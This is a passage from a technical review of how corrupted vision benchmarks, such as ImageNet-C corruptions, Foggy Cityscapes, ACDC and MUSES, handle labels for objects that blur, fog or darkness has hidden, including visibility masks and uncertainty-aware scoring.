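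| Side of box | Shift of 1 pixel | Shift of 2 pixels | Shift of 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pixels | 0.72 (5) | 0.53 (1) | 0.21 (0) |
| 32 pixels | 0.88 (8) | 0.78 (6) | 0.55 (2) |
| 100 pixels | 0.96 (10) | 0.92 (9) | 0.82 (7) |

With a 2-pixel shift, a perfect detection of the 12-pixel object gets full credit under PASCAL's rule but a tenth of that under COCO's.

Elastic transformation causes this problem most directly, because it moves pixels without blurring them much. Results on aerial photographs may show it. In *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, He, Ding and colleagues (2023) applied all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions to the 937 test images of DOTA, a dataset of ships, planes, vehicles and other objects seen from above. The eleven detectors they tested kept 52 to 60 per cent of their clean AP at IoU 0.5.

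One of these detectors, ReDet, beat an earlier design called RoI Transformer on 18 of the 19 corruptions. The exception was elastic transformation, where ReDet scored 33.2 and RoI Transformer 35.0. When He and colleagues gave RoI Transformer a more modern backbone, ConvNeXt-T, it also improved on every corruption except elastic transformation, where its score dropped to 32.0. If the boxes stayed in place while the objects moved, better recognition would raise the score very little, which would explain why neither detector improved on this corruption. It would not explain why both scored slightly lower than the original RoI Transformer, and He and colleagues did not test the idea.

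Zoom blur averages the photograph with enlarged copies of itself, which smears each object outward from the centre of the image. At severity 5, the middle of the smear is about 15 per cent farther from the centre than the object was. An object 13 pixels to the right of the centre and 13 pixels above it shifts about 2 pixels right and 2 pixels up, and objects farther out shift more. The inherited box still surrounds the unenlarged copy, but that copy is faint and overlaps all the others.

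In the aerial tests by He and colleagues, all eleven detectors scored lowest on zoom blur, between 14 and 18. They corrupted each photograph before cutting it into pieces 1,024 pixels wide. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, severity 5 smears an object at the left or right edge over 600 pixels, many times the length of a car. The low scores are therefore probably due in large part to objects that no detector could have placed correctly.

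The image alone does not determine the right box for a motion-blurred object, so a benchmark should specify which convention it uses. If blur smears a 12-pixel object sideways by 4 pixels, a box around the whole smear measures 16 by 12 pixels and has an IoU of 0.75 with the inherited box, compared with 0.96 for a 100-pixel object. If the smear extends to one side only, a detector that places a 12-pixel box at its middle will be off by 2 pixels.

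Blurred edges can also reduce the advantage of a detector that draws tight boxes. Cascade R-CNN adjusts each box in several stages, which helps mostly at strict IoU thresholds. In the 2019 tests it beat Faster R-CNN by 4.1 points on clean COCO images but by only 1.9 on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that later stages cannot recover information lost when a corruption damages the backbone's features. Boxes inherited from the clean images may add to the effect, since a detector cannot fit a box tightly around an edge that has moved or spread.

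### Why occluded objects disappear sooner

A partly hidden object has fewer pixels to identify it, so a corruption can make it undetectable while a fully visible object of the same size remains detectable. With noise, the detectability score from the previous section grows with the square root of the number of visible pixels. For example, a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall who differs from the background by 0.1 in brightness scores 8.3 in one colour channel at severity 5, well above the rough requirement of 5. If a parked car hides 80 per cent of the pedestrian, the remaining 200 pixels score only 3.7, which is below the requirement.

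Blur has a stronger effect, because it mixes the object with whatever is in front of it. Suppose the same pedestrian stands behind a fence and is visible only through a vertical gap 4 pixels wide. After a Gaussian blur with σ = 6, the pixel at the middle of the gap gets about 26 per cent of its brightness from the pedestrian and the rest from the fence. Without the fence, a pixel at the middle of the body would get about 90 per cent from the pedestrian.

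The visible part may also be hard to identify even when it covers many pixels. A head above a car roof is distinctive, but a strip of dark coat could be a post or a bin. Someone who recognises the strip in a clean photograph may be relying on a button or a fold, and as the corruption gets stronger, that detail disappears before the strip does.

The size of a box does not always show how little of an object is visible. COCO's annotators outline only the visible part, so a bus partly hidden by a wall may count as small. But if a person stands behind a tree trunk and is visible on both sides of it, the box also spans the trunk and can be large even though the visible parts are narrow.

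Some corruptions occlude objects that were visible in the original image. To make DOTA-Cloudy, their second aerial test set, He and colleagues laid clouds extracted from satellite images over the DOTA photographs. Detectors kept 79 to 86 per cent of their clean AP. In the example the researchers display, results away from the clouds were almost unchanged. Planes under cloud were easier to detect there than small vehicles, but the researchers report no scores by object size to support this.

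The program that adds the clouds also records their position and thickness. The method reduces the ground's contrast in proportion to the cloud's brightness, so a cloud at 90 per cent of full brightness leaves a tenth of the contrast beneath it. A benchmark maker could use this record to list the boxes under thick cloud automatically, then have people check only the doubtful ones. The same approach should work for frost and spatter, which also cover only parts of an image.

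### Ignoring, grouping or redrawing boxes

Detection datasets already have ways to exclude objects that would make scoring unfair. PASCAL VOC marks an object as "difficult" if, for example, people can identify it only with substantial help from context. Its evaluator neither counts such an object as missed nor penalises a detector for finding it. COCO marks dense groups as "crowd" regions and ignores unmatched detections that fall mostly inside them. KITTI, a driving dataset recorded with cameras and a laser scanner, marks regions as "DontCare" where annotators did not label the objects, for instance because they were too far from the scanner.

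These flags describe the original photographs, so they do not change when the image is blurred. A corrupted benchmark needs its own flags for each corruption and severity. If blurring makes three of the ten cars in a photograph invisible, and a detector finds six of the other seven without false alarms, it scores 0.60 with the original annotations. It scores 6/7, or 0.86, if the three invisible cars are flagged.

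However, a detector can fill a large ignored region with guesses without losing any points, so each flag should cover as little of the image as possible. Flags also change which objects count at each severity. Severity 5 might keep only large, easy objects and so produce a higher score than severity 4. For a fair comparison, the score on clean images must be calculated on the same objects. A carmaker measuring missed pedestrians still needs the score without flags.

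COCO's standard tool already reports AP by object size, which requires no new labels. These scores can reveal a corruption that harms only small objects, which the overall score may hide. But the score for small objects doesn't distinguish invisible objects from visible ones that the detector missed. Size is also a poor substitute for visibility. A square object 19 pixels wide with a contrast of 0.1 counts as small in COCO, but should still be detectable at severity 5 according to the noise estimate in the previous section. Removing all small objects would therefore discard many valid boxes.

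KITTI groups objects by visibility as well as size. Its "easy" level includes only fully visible objects with boxes at least 40 pixels tall. The "moderate" and "hard" levels both have a minimum height of 25 pixels, but "moderate" allows partly occluded objects and "hard" allows ones that are difficult to see. A corrupted benchmark could use similar groups where the original annotations record occlusion.

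The most direct check is to have new annotators draw boxes on the corrupted image without seeing the clean one. Their boxes show which objects people can still find, and where those objects are after an elastic transformation has moved them. People also overlook visible objects, so other annotators should box the clean copies for comparison. If annotators find 90 per cent of the inherited boxes in clean photographs and 63 per cent in blurred ones, the corruption accounts for a loss of 30 per cent (1 − 0.63/0.90), rather than the 37 per cent missed in the blurred images. Matching should use a low IoU threshold, since two 12-pixel square boxes offset by one pixel horizontally and vertically have an IoU of only 0.72.

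Real photographs taken in bad conditions have labels of this kind because there is no clean version to copy labels from. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather or daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. In other conditions, it kept 99 per cent of its score on rainy images, 85 per cent on snowy ones and 72 per cent at night. These figures are much higher than the 33 per cent on Cityscapes-C, but the gap may come from differences in the scenes rather than from better labels. Michaelis and colleagues also note that many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads.

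Redrawing every box would mean drawing roughly 2.7 million, because COCO's validation set has about 36,000 labelled objects and each appears in 75 corrupted copies. Becker and colleagues describe a less laborious design in which each photograph receives only one corruption at one severity, assigned in rotation. This reduces the number of boxes to about 36,000, but it tests each combination on fewer photographs.

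A benchmark maker who only wants to estimate q needs to check far fewer boxes. If q is 24 per cent, an estimate from a random sample of 400 boxes would usually be within about 4 percentage points of it. That is accurate enough to estimate the ceiling on AP for one corruption at one severity, but the benchmark maker would still not know which of the unchecked boxes are invalid.

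## Checking segmentation masks under synthetic fog, snow and noise

A corruption can invalidate part of a segmentation mask and leave the rest valid. In fog, for example, the near end of a row of parked cars may stay clear while the far end fades to white. Researchers who corrupt Cityscapes for segmentation usually still keep the whole mask. Most corruptions change pixel colours without moving objects in the image, so the mask still lines up, and drawing a new one by hand is slow.

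### How Foggy Cityscapes adds fog

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, created Foggy Cityscapes because real foggy photographs are difficult to collect and annotate. They added fog to clear photographs with a standard optical model, which mixes the colour of the scene, R, with the colour of the fog, L:

I = R × t + L × (1 − t), where t = exp(−βd).

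I is the pixel's resulting colour, d is the distance in metres from the camera to the object, and β is the fog's density. The transmission t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera.

The distances come from Cityscapes' stereo pairs, which are photographs taken by two cameras side by side. The nearer an object is, the more it shifts between the two pictures. Depth maps calculated from these shifts contain errors and large holes, which the Foggy Cityscapes software repairs. It discards depths where the colours of the two pictures disagree, divides the photograph into about 2,000 small patches and fits a plane to the depths in each reliable patch. It then fills the gaps in each unreliable patch using the plane of a reliable patch that is similar in colour and position. Finally, it converts depth to distance, calculates t and smooths the result while following the edges in the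 clear photograph.

Sakaridis and colleagues kept only 550 of the 3,475 finely annotated Cityscapes training and validation images. Each image had to have an overcast sky, because sharp shadows look wrong in fog, and the software had to take the fog's colour from a pixel labelled "sky". The foggy images reuse the original masks.

The dataset has five fog densities, from β = 0.005 to 0.06 per metre. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) lists only the three lightest, and the table shows those three. Visibility is 2.996/β, the distance at which t falls to 5 per cent.

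| β per metre | Visibility | Light from 50 m | Light from 150 m | Light from 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 47% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 5% | 0.25% |

A building 300 metres away therefore loses about three quarters of its contrast in the lightest of the three fogs and practically all of it in the densest, but its mask is the same in both.

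### Which masks lose their support

The distant walker in the street photograph is 30 pixels tall. With a focal length of about 2,260 pixels, roughly that of the Cityscapes cameras, a person of average height would appear this tall at about 130 metres. At β = 0.02, 7 per cent of the light from that distance reaches the camera. If the walker's coat has a brightness of 0.2 and the fog behind him 0.9, the difference shrinks from 0.7 to 0.05, or about 13 of 256 brightness levels, which is enough for a faint silhouette. A difference of 0.1 between his coat and trousers shrinks to about two levels, so an observer might see something upright but be unable to tell whether it is a person or a post.

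At β = 0.06, the densest fog setting in the dataset, even the person's silhouette differs from the fog by less than a tenth of an intensity level, so rounding erases it. The mask carried over from the clear image still labels about 200 pixels there as "person".

A benchmark maker could use the distance map to compute a visibility mask, which marks the pixels whose content the fog has hidden. The simplest rule is to mark every pixel where t is below 5 per cent. However, this treats dark and pale objects alike. If an observer needs a difference of 0.02, or about five levels, an object that differs from the fog by C remains visible up to a distance of

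ln(C / 0.02) / β.

At β = 0.02, the dark coat stays visible up to 178 metres, but a pale coat that differs from the fog by 0.1 disappears at 80 metres. The 5 per cent rule would put the limit at 150 metres for both. A better method is to measure each object's contrast with its surroundings in the clear image, calculate how much of it remains in the fog, and, if too little remains, mark the object as "void" so that the score ignores it. The threshold of five levels is an assumption, and small objects probably need more contrast than large ones, so people would have to check a sample of the results.

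Errors in the distance map matter most for the objects that are hardest to see. The Cityscapes cameras are about 22 centimetres apart, so an object at 150 metres shifts by only about 3.3 pixels between the two pictures. If the estimated shift is off by half a pixel, the software will place the object at 130 or 177 metres, and t at β = 0.02 will be 7 or 3 per cent instead of 5. The visibility mask should therefore use the t that the software applied to the image, even where it is physically wrong, because what an observer can see depends on how much fog was added.

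*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) points out that the fog formula needs distance, whereas datasets such as Cityscapes provide depth. Depth measures only how far ahead an object is, so it understates the distance to objects towards the sides. At the left or right edge of a Cityscapes frame, a depth of 150 metres corresponds to a distance of about 165 metres, and using the distance lowers t from 5 to 3.7 per cent. The same paper attributes artefacts in Foggy Cityscapes to inaccurate depth, and uses computer-rendered street scenes with complete and exact depth.

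Smoothing can blur the fog across the edge of an object. To address this, *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) introduces a revised dataset, Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, which uses the annotated outlines of objects to keep the fog on either side separate. This generally preserves the edges between near and far objects better. But because the labels helped create the test images, a sudden change in the fog may follow an annotated outline exactly and help a model find it.

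Very thick fog makes a distant building the same colour as the sky, so an observer cannot tell which of them a pale area contains. If a model labels the whole area "sky", the sky pixels are scored as correct and the building pixels as wrong, although the evidence was the same for both. A visibility mask should exclude the whole area.

A simulator provides exact distances, but its class labels do not show what is visible through fog. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, checks its vehicle boxes against a simulated camera that assigns each pixel a class from the simulator's description of the scene. This can reveal boxes around vehicles hidden behind other objects, but such a camera would label a car the same way in clear air and in thick fog.

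The failures of a model trained in clear weather are also a poor guide to which objects the corruption has hidden. In *FogDrive*'s dense fog, a detector trained on clear images found 25 per cent of the vehicles, while one trained on foggy images found 59 per cent. Many of the vehicles the first detector missed were therefore probably still visible.

Segmentation gives similar evidence. Sakaridis and colleagues trained an existing network further on 498 images with fog at β = 0.01, then scored it separately for pixels at different distances. Its scores improved at every distance, most of all beyond 50 metres. The original network had probably missed information that remained in the foggy images, although the extra training may also have taught it to guess what usually stands in the distance.

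Inherited masks can be useful for training even when they are unsuitable for testing. Extra training on synthetic fog with these masks raised mean IoU on 101 real foggy photographs from 34.9 to 37.8 per cent. Training with denser fog, at β = 0.02, raised it only to 36.1 per cent. Perhaps the denser fog hid more of the labelled objects and so trained the network to predict labels without visible evidence, but the real fog may also have been lighter.

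### Fog, snow and frost without depth

The fog in ImageNet-C does not depend on distance. Hendrycks and Dietterich generated it with the diamond-square algorithm, which draws random cloud patterns. Their code adds a pattern to the image and rescales the result, which reduces the original contrast throughout the image to about 40 per cent at severity 1 and 25 per cent at severity 5. At severity 5, a car 10 metres away and the walker at 130 metres both keep about a quarter of their contrast. In Foggy Cityscapes at β = 0.02, the car keeps 82 per cent and the walker keeps 7 per cent. ImageNet-C's fog therefore removes too much contrast from the car and too little from the walker, and a visibility mask made for one kind of fog would be wrong for the other.

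Ignoring distance is reasonable for frost, because ice on a lens or window blocks near and far objects alike. The code darkens the photograph, adds a picture of ice and clips the sum at white. At severity 5, under the brightest ice, every pixel with an original brightness above about 0.42 turns pure white. A nearby white van can disappear while a distant pedestrian in a gap in the ice stays visible. A benchmark maker can find the lost pixels without a depth map by saving the ice picture and recording where the code clipped the sum.

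In snow, a flake close to the lens can hide anything behind it, and the many flakes between the camera and a distant building make the building fade. ImageNet-C's snow has no depth, so it reproduces only the first effect. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for estimating motion and depth, instead places snow, rain and fog in the three-dimensional scene.

Other datasets add fog without a stereo camera by estimating depth from a single photograph. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses the same exponential formula for fog as Foggy Cityscapes. *CD-COCO* (2023) blends pictures of real fog against a black background into COCO photographs, with more fog where the estimated depth is greater. It divides each depth by the largest depth in the photograph, so the back wall of a small room in one photograph can get as much fog as a distant hill in another.

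Fog density settings (β) are not comparable across studies when depth has no fixed unit. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* notes that one earlier study used β = 2, 3 and 4 with depth estimated from single images, and attributes the difference from Foggy Cityscapes' values largely to different depth scales. A benchmark should therefore publish its transmission maps, so that anyone can compute a visibility mask whether or not the depths were in metres.

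### Noise and the 2019 segmentation benchmark

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) tested models on 19 corruptions of Cityscapes and two other datasets. Sixteen of the corruptions came from the ImageNet-C code, including some of its extra ones, but zoom blur, elastic transformation and pixelation were left out. Zoom blur and elastic transformation move edges, so omitting them avoided most of the mismatch between the corrupted images and the masks inherited from the clean ones.

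They added three corruptions that imitate real cameras: noise that is stronger in dark areas, lens blur that increases towards the edges, and barrel distortion. For the distortion, they warped the masks along with the images. Each pixel in a warped mask has to copy the class of its nearest neighbour, because averaging class numbers produces false labels. In the usual Cityscapes numbering, person is 11, rider 12 and car 13, so averaging a person and a car would produce a rider.

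The table shows the mean IoU on Cityscapes of Kamann and Rother's reference model, DeepLabv3+, with its strongest backbone, Xception-71. They averaged the scores over all available severities but left out severities 4 and 5 for noise because noise harmed the models so much.

| Corruption | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| None | 78.6 |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4 |
| Barrel distortion, with warped masks | 71.0 |
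| Fog | 64.1 |
| Defocus blur | 60.9 |
| Noise stronger in dark areas | 50.2 |
| Frost | 20.2 |
| Snow | 18.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9 |

The drop under Gaussian noise mostly reflects model fragility, because missing evidence can explain only a small part of it. At the strongest noise level included here (σ = 0.18), the earlier detectability formula gives a score of 79 in one colour channel for a 20,000-pixel car with a contrast of 0.1, far above the rough requirement of 5. A distant pole with the same contrast, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, scores 3.5, so its mask may well be invalid. But most pixels in a street scene belong to large areas that people could still make out, even if noise hides the texture that helps to tell a wall from a building.

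The same noise setting also affects datasets differently. At severity 3, Kamann and Rother measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.8 decibels on Cityscapes and 12.1 on ADE20K, a collection of varied indoor and outdoor scenes. Cityscapes photographs are probably darker, so the same noise is larger relative to the signal. Auditing masks on one dataset would not show which masks are valid on the other.

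*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* updated this work in 2025 with 76 segmentation models. It uses all 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and scores the predictions against the ground-truth masks. Two of these corruptions, elastic transformation and zoom blur, move image content, so some correct predictions will count as errors unless the masks move with it. The study leaves depth-based corruptions for segmentation to future work.

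It also compared scores on corrupted Cityscapes images with scores on ACDC, a dataset of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Models that did well across the synthetic corruptions tended to do well on ACDC. When each corruption was considered separately, the correlation was strong for snow but weak for fog. The study concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real conditions. That may be true for ranking models, but the correlation does not show that the masks are valid.

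### Why mean IoU hides the damage

Large objects dominate IoU, as in the earlier example of the near person and the distant walker. This bias matters more in fog because fog hides distant objects first, and a car 100 metres away covers only about a hundredth of the image area it would cover at 10 metres.

The loss of distant detail is especially hard to detect on roads. With a camera 1.2 metres above a flat road, all the road surface beyond 150 metres lies in a strip about 18 pixels high, just below the horizon. Dense fog can erase this strip and hardly change the IoU for "road".

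Averaging over classes helps to reveal damage to classes that are always thin, such as poles, but a small change in the mean can still hide a large loss in one class. If the IoU for "pole" halves from 0.60 to 0.30, the mean over Cityscapes' 19 classes falls by only 1.6 percentage points.

Blur also makes the position of each edge uncertain. If a model draws every edge one pixel too far inward, a pole 4 pixels wide loses half its width and its IoU drops to about 0.5, while a car of 200 by 100 pixels with the same error still scores 0.97. When the blur is too strong for anyone to locate the edge precisely, a benchmark could mark a narrow band around it as void, but on a pole this band might cover the whole object.

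Kamann and Rother observed that blur caused errors especially on distant objects, and that models missed people or confused them with riders. In one blurred example, the model also labelled large areas of road as pavement. Lost detail could explain the errors on people, but probably not the error on the road.

Sakaridis and colleagues scored each range of distances separately, which prevents results on near objects from concealing the loss of far ones. Like AP by object size, these scores still don't distinguish objects hidden by fog from visible objects the model missed, so a benchmark would also need a visibility mask within each range. Beyond 400 metres, most of the pixels in their test were sky, which looks much the same with or without fog, so a high score there would be weak evidence that a model can recognise distant objects.

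## Marking what cannot be seen in real fog, night, rain and snow

A real foggy photograph does not record how much light the fog blocked, so a benchmark maker cannot simply compute a visibility mask as with synthetic fog, and people have to mark the hidden parts. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, had this done for 4,006 street photographs, with 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 at night. They filmed from a car in Switzerland, drove each route again in clear daylight, and used satellite positioning to pair every photograph with a clear one from almost the same place.

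### How ACDC's annotators work

The annotation takes two stages, and comparing their results gives the invalid mask.

1. The annotator sees only the photograph taken in bad conditions. She labels the pixels whose class is beyond doubt, using the 19 Cityscapes classes, and leaves the rest blank.
2. She then looks at the matching clear photograph and at the video from which the bad one came. With their help she fills in blank areas and corrects mistakes.
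3. Pixels that are still unclear stay blank, and neither training nor scoring uses them.
4. A labelled pixel is invalid if its label changed between the two stages, and valid if it stayed the same.

In one snowy photograph, for example, the annotator left a patch at the lower right blank. The clear photograph showed that the patch was road, so it was labeled "road" and marked invalid.

A professional team annotated the images, with quality control after each stage. The work took an average of 3.3 hours per image and about 13,000 hours for the whole dataset. Of all pixels, 84.9 per cent were valid, 7.5 per cent were invalid and 7.5 per cent had no label. Annotators had only 20 minutes for the second stage, excluding quality control, so some of the unlabelled pixels might have become clear with more effort. Their instructions were to start with road users and with distant or unclear objects.

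### What the mask measures

ACDC's mask records where labels changed, which does not always match where visibility was poor. If an annotator carelessly labels a plainly visible wall as "building" and corrects it in the second stage, the wall is marked invalid. Conversely, if she guesses that a grey strip beside the road is pavement and the clear photograph confirms it, the strip is marked valid even if the original image did not show what it was.

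Some corrections are evidence of poor visibility. For example, darkness may lead an annotator to label a black area confidently as part of a building, then learn that it is sky. By keeping the labels from both stages, a benchmark maker could separate the blanks that annotators filled from the labels they corrected, and then inspect the corrections.

The same researchers had recorded visibility more directly in Dark Zurich, a dataset with 201 annotated night photographs. According to *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020), the annotator first looks at the night image alone and marks the regions she can identify with certainty. This mask stays fixed when she later labels the image with the help of a daytime photograph, so correcting a label cannot make a visible region invalid.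 The method relies on annotators to judge their own certainty.

To check these judgements, different people annotated 20 of the images a second time. They agreed with the first annotators on whether a pixel was valid for 95 per cent of the labelled pixels. About a quarter of the labelled pixels in Dark Zurich are invalid (90.2 million of 366.8 million). If the share was similar in the 20 images, the invalid regions marked by the two annotators of an image would overlap with an IoU of about 0.8, which is good agreement for regions that often have no sharp edge.

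A daytime photograph of the same place shows the buildings and road, but not the pedestrians and cars that were there at night. ACDC's video can help reveal these, because a person who is invisible in one frame may step into the headlights a moment later. The day and night photographs were also taken from slightly different positions, so Dark Zurich's annotators drew hidden regions cautiously and left unlabelled margins along their edges.

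### Uncertainty-aware IoU

Ordinary IoU gives a model no credit for withholding a label where the image is unreadable. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool therefore devised uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU), which they first presented in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019), when Dark Zurich had 151 annotated night images. A model may now answer "invalid" for a pixel instead of naming a class. The evaluator keeps the three counts of ordinary IoU, true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), but no longer counts withheld pixels as false negatives. Instead, it sorts them into two new groups for each class:

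- true invalids (TI), pixels of the class that both the model and the annotators call invalid;
- false invalids (FI), pixels of the class that the model calls invalid but the annotators could identify.

The score is

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI).

Suppose a night photograph contains 1,000 pixels of the class "person". A person under a street lamp covers 800 of them, all valid, and the distant walker, now in complete darkness, covers the other 200, all invalid. The table compares a model that labels every pixel with the same model when it withholds its least confident labels.

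| | Labels every pixel | Withholds doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 700 | 680 |
| True invalids | 0 | 150 |
| False positives | 100 | 100 |
| False negatives | 300 | 130 |
| False invalids | 0 | 40 |
| UIoU | 700 / 1,100 = 0.64 | 830 / 1,100 = 0.75 |

When the model labels every pixel, it gets 100 pixels of the lit person wrong and misses the walker entirely. When it withholds labels for 150 of the walker's pixels, it gains credit for all 150. It also withholds labels for 40 pixels of the lit person. It loses credit for the 20 it had labeled correctly, but the other 20 were already wrong and don't change its score. A model cannot do well by withholding every label, because it would get credit only for the 200 dark pixels and score 0.2.

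On an invalid pixel, predicting "invalid" earns the same credit as predicting the true class. On a valid pixel, withholding a label is slightly better than giving a wrong one, because both count against the pixel's true class but the wrong label also adds a false positive to another class.

Most segmentation models do not label pixels "invalid" by themselves. They give each pixel a probability for every class, usually using softmax, and the highest probability is the model's confidence. The evaluator chooses a threshold and counts every pixel with lower confidence as labeled "invalid". When Sakaridis and colleagues tested four models on Dark Zurich, the best threshold for each model raised its score about 2 to 3 points above its ordinary IoU.

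These gains are somewhat overstated, because finding the best threshold requires the test labels. ACDC avoids choosing a threshold by using average UIoU (AUIoU), the mean UIoU over thresholds from 0 to 1. A model that assigns full confidence to every pixel never withholds a label, so its AUIoU equals its ordinary IoU, a baseline that any useful confidence estimate should beat.

### How well models report their own uncertainty

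Sakaridis and colleagues tested DeepLabv3+, training a separate copy for each condition. They scored the same predictions with three kinds of confidence: constant, softmax, and a perfect version taken from the annotators' invalid mask.

| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 100% | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Softmax | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| True invalid mask | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

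At night, softmax confidence scored 59.1, no better than constant confidence at 59.2. The true mask raised the score to 67.1. In fog, rain and snow, softmax confidence did worse than constant confidence. The true mask helped most at night and least in rain and snow.

Even with the true mask, the night score was 33 points short of perfect. The model gets full credit for withholding its labels in hidden regions, so the lost points come from pixels that the annotators had labelled in the night image before they saw the clear one.

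Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that softmax is a poor guide to confidence. AUIoU averages over confidence thresholds, which probably also contributes to softmax's low scores. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of being right about a valid pixel. If it outputs a confidence of 1, its expected credit is 0.8. If it outputs 0.8, the evaluator withholds the pixel at every threshold above 0.8, and the expected credit falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. AUIoU therefore favours confidence values near 0 or 1, and a model with accurate probabilities can score below one that always outputs a confidence of 1.

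At night, using the true mask raised the score for sky from 84.2 to 98.5 and the score for vegetation from 76.1 to 92.7, but the score for people only from 67.4 to 70.2, so much of the gain came from black sky and dark trees. In fog, the score for sky hardly changed, while the score for people rose from 53.5 to 63.2.

Softmax confidence improved the night score for sky to 87.9 but lowered the score for people to 62.1. For safety, anyone using AUIoU to choose a model for a car should therefore check the scores for people and vehicles separately.

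Training a model to find hidden regions did not solve the problem either. Sakaridis and colleagues used ACDC's true invalid masks to train a model's additional output for detecting unfamiliar content. The learned confidence scored 52.0 over all conditions, compared with 53.0 for constant confidence.

### Extra sensors and separate objects in MUSES

*MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) extended ACDC's method to individual objects and gave annotators more evidence. Of its 2,500 annotated street photographs from Switzerland, 500 show clear days, 1,000 show fog, rain or snow by day, and 1,000 show nights with and without bad weather.

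The recording car carried an ordinary camera, a laser scanner (lidar), a radar, and an event camera, which records brightness changes at each pixel instead of whole images. In the first stage, annotators worked from the ordinary photograph alone. In the second, they could also consult brightened versions of it, the lidar and event data, neighbouring video frames, and a clear-weather recording of the same place. Annotating an image took 4.6 hours on average, split equally between the stages. After the second stage, the dataset had roughly one and a half times as many labelled objects as after the first.

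The labels are panoptic, which means that each pixel gets a class and that objects such as cars and people also get separate outlines. An annotator may know that a dark shape consists of cars but be unable to tell where one ends and the next begins. MUSES therefore has a difficulty map with three values:

- "not difficult", if the class and the object stayed the same in both stages;
- "difficult instance", if the class stayed the same but the annotator changed the object or could not determine it;
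- "difficult class", if the class changed or remained unknown.

"Difficult class" covers 44 per cent of pixels at night and 10 per cent by day. The separate value for objects matters most for bicycles, which often stand close together. Annotators were sure of the class but not of which individual object the pixel belonged to for 31 per cent of bicycle pixels, compared with 2 per cent for people and less than 1 per cent for cars.

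To score models on this task, Brödermann and colleagues adapted panoptic quality (PQ). A predicted object matches a true one if their IoU is above 0.5, and

PQ = sum of the matched IoUs / (matches + ½ × false alarms + ½ × missed objects).

In their version, a pixel becomes a wild card if the model correctly assigns it low confidence, while low confidence on an easy pixel counts as an error. They average the score over all 256 pairs of 16 class-confidence thresholds and 16 object-confidence thresholds.

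The results resemble those for ACDC, although the model was newer. Camera-only Mask2Former scored 46.9 with constant confidence, 44.3 with confidence derived from its own outputs, and 75.2 with the true difficulty maps.

That gain of 28 points overstates what better confidence estimates could achieve in practice, because the scoring rule gives credit for withheld pixels. If a car is mostly hidden and the model correctly withholds 60 per cent of its pixels, the evaluator counts the car as found and fills in those pixels with the true label. The car then has an IoU of at least 0.6, even if the model labelled the rest of it as wall.

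A region hidden from one sensor may be visible to another. Lidar may detect a parked car in total darkness, and high confidence would then be justified for a model that uses lidar. Brödermann and colleagues therefore say that their reasons for rewarding low confidence apply only to camera-only models. In their tests, adding the other three sensors raised ordinary PQ at night from 39.4 to 49.7.

### Excluding hidden regions or keeping them

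Many segmentation benchmarks exclude regions that annotators cannot identify. WildDash, a driving benchmark built around visual hazards, has reliable labels according to Sakaridis and colleagues, but it gives no class to unidentifiable regions within an image. It also contains some whole images that a model should reject, and for these it accepts "invalid" as well as the true class where one exists. Dark Zurich applies the same principle to parts of an image and also penalizes models for withholding labels where people can identify the content.

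BDD100K's segmentation set has 10,000 images, including 345 night scenes that annotators labelled using the same procedure as for clear daytime images. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the night scenes and found severe errors in about 70 per cent of them, such as dark sky labelled as building. A model that correctly identified the sky would lose points. For their own tests, they kept only 87 images without obvious errors. The 70 per cent figure is their own judgement, made while presenting a rival dataset, but one would expect this kind of error when people have to label things they cannot see.

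The argument for excluding hidden regions is that errors there reflect lost information rather than a fragile model. Exclusion also takes less work, because the scene doesn't have to be recorded twice, and it avoids labels that depend on an imperfectly matched photograph.

The case for including hidden regions in the score is safety. If the score ignores the part of the image where a pedestrian is hidden, a model can label it "road" with complete confidence and without penalty. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that a model should report low confidence there, so that the driving system does not rely on its answer. Their score rewards this and penalises confident mistakes.

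The choice of labels can change a score considerably. Brödermann and colleagues evaluated one trained model against the labels from each stage of MUSES. Its PQ was 58.0 on the first-stage labels, which mostly leave out what annotators could not see, and 46.9 on the final labels, which include much of it. At night the figures were 51.7 and 39.4. The final labels also correct mistakes, which accounts for part of the difference, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much the hidden regions lower the score.

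Keeping hidden regions has its own weakness, because it rewards guesses. A model that has learned that sky usually lies above roofs can correctly label a black area above a roof without any evidence from that area.

Datasets that publish both labels and a mask let evaluators either count hidden regions or exclude them. In the example of the lit person and the dark walker, the model that labels every pixel scores 0.64 if the walker counts. If he is excluded and the false positives lie outside his region, it scores 700/900, or 0.78. A benchmark that leaves hidden regions unlabelled can report only the second score.

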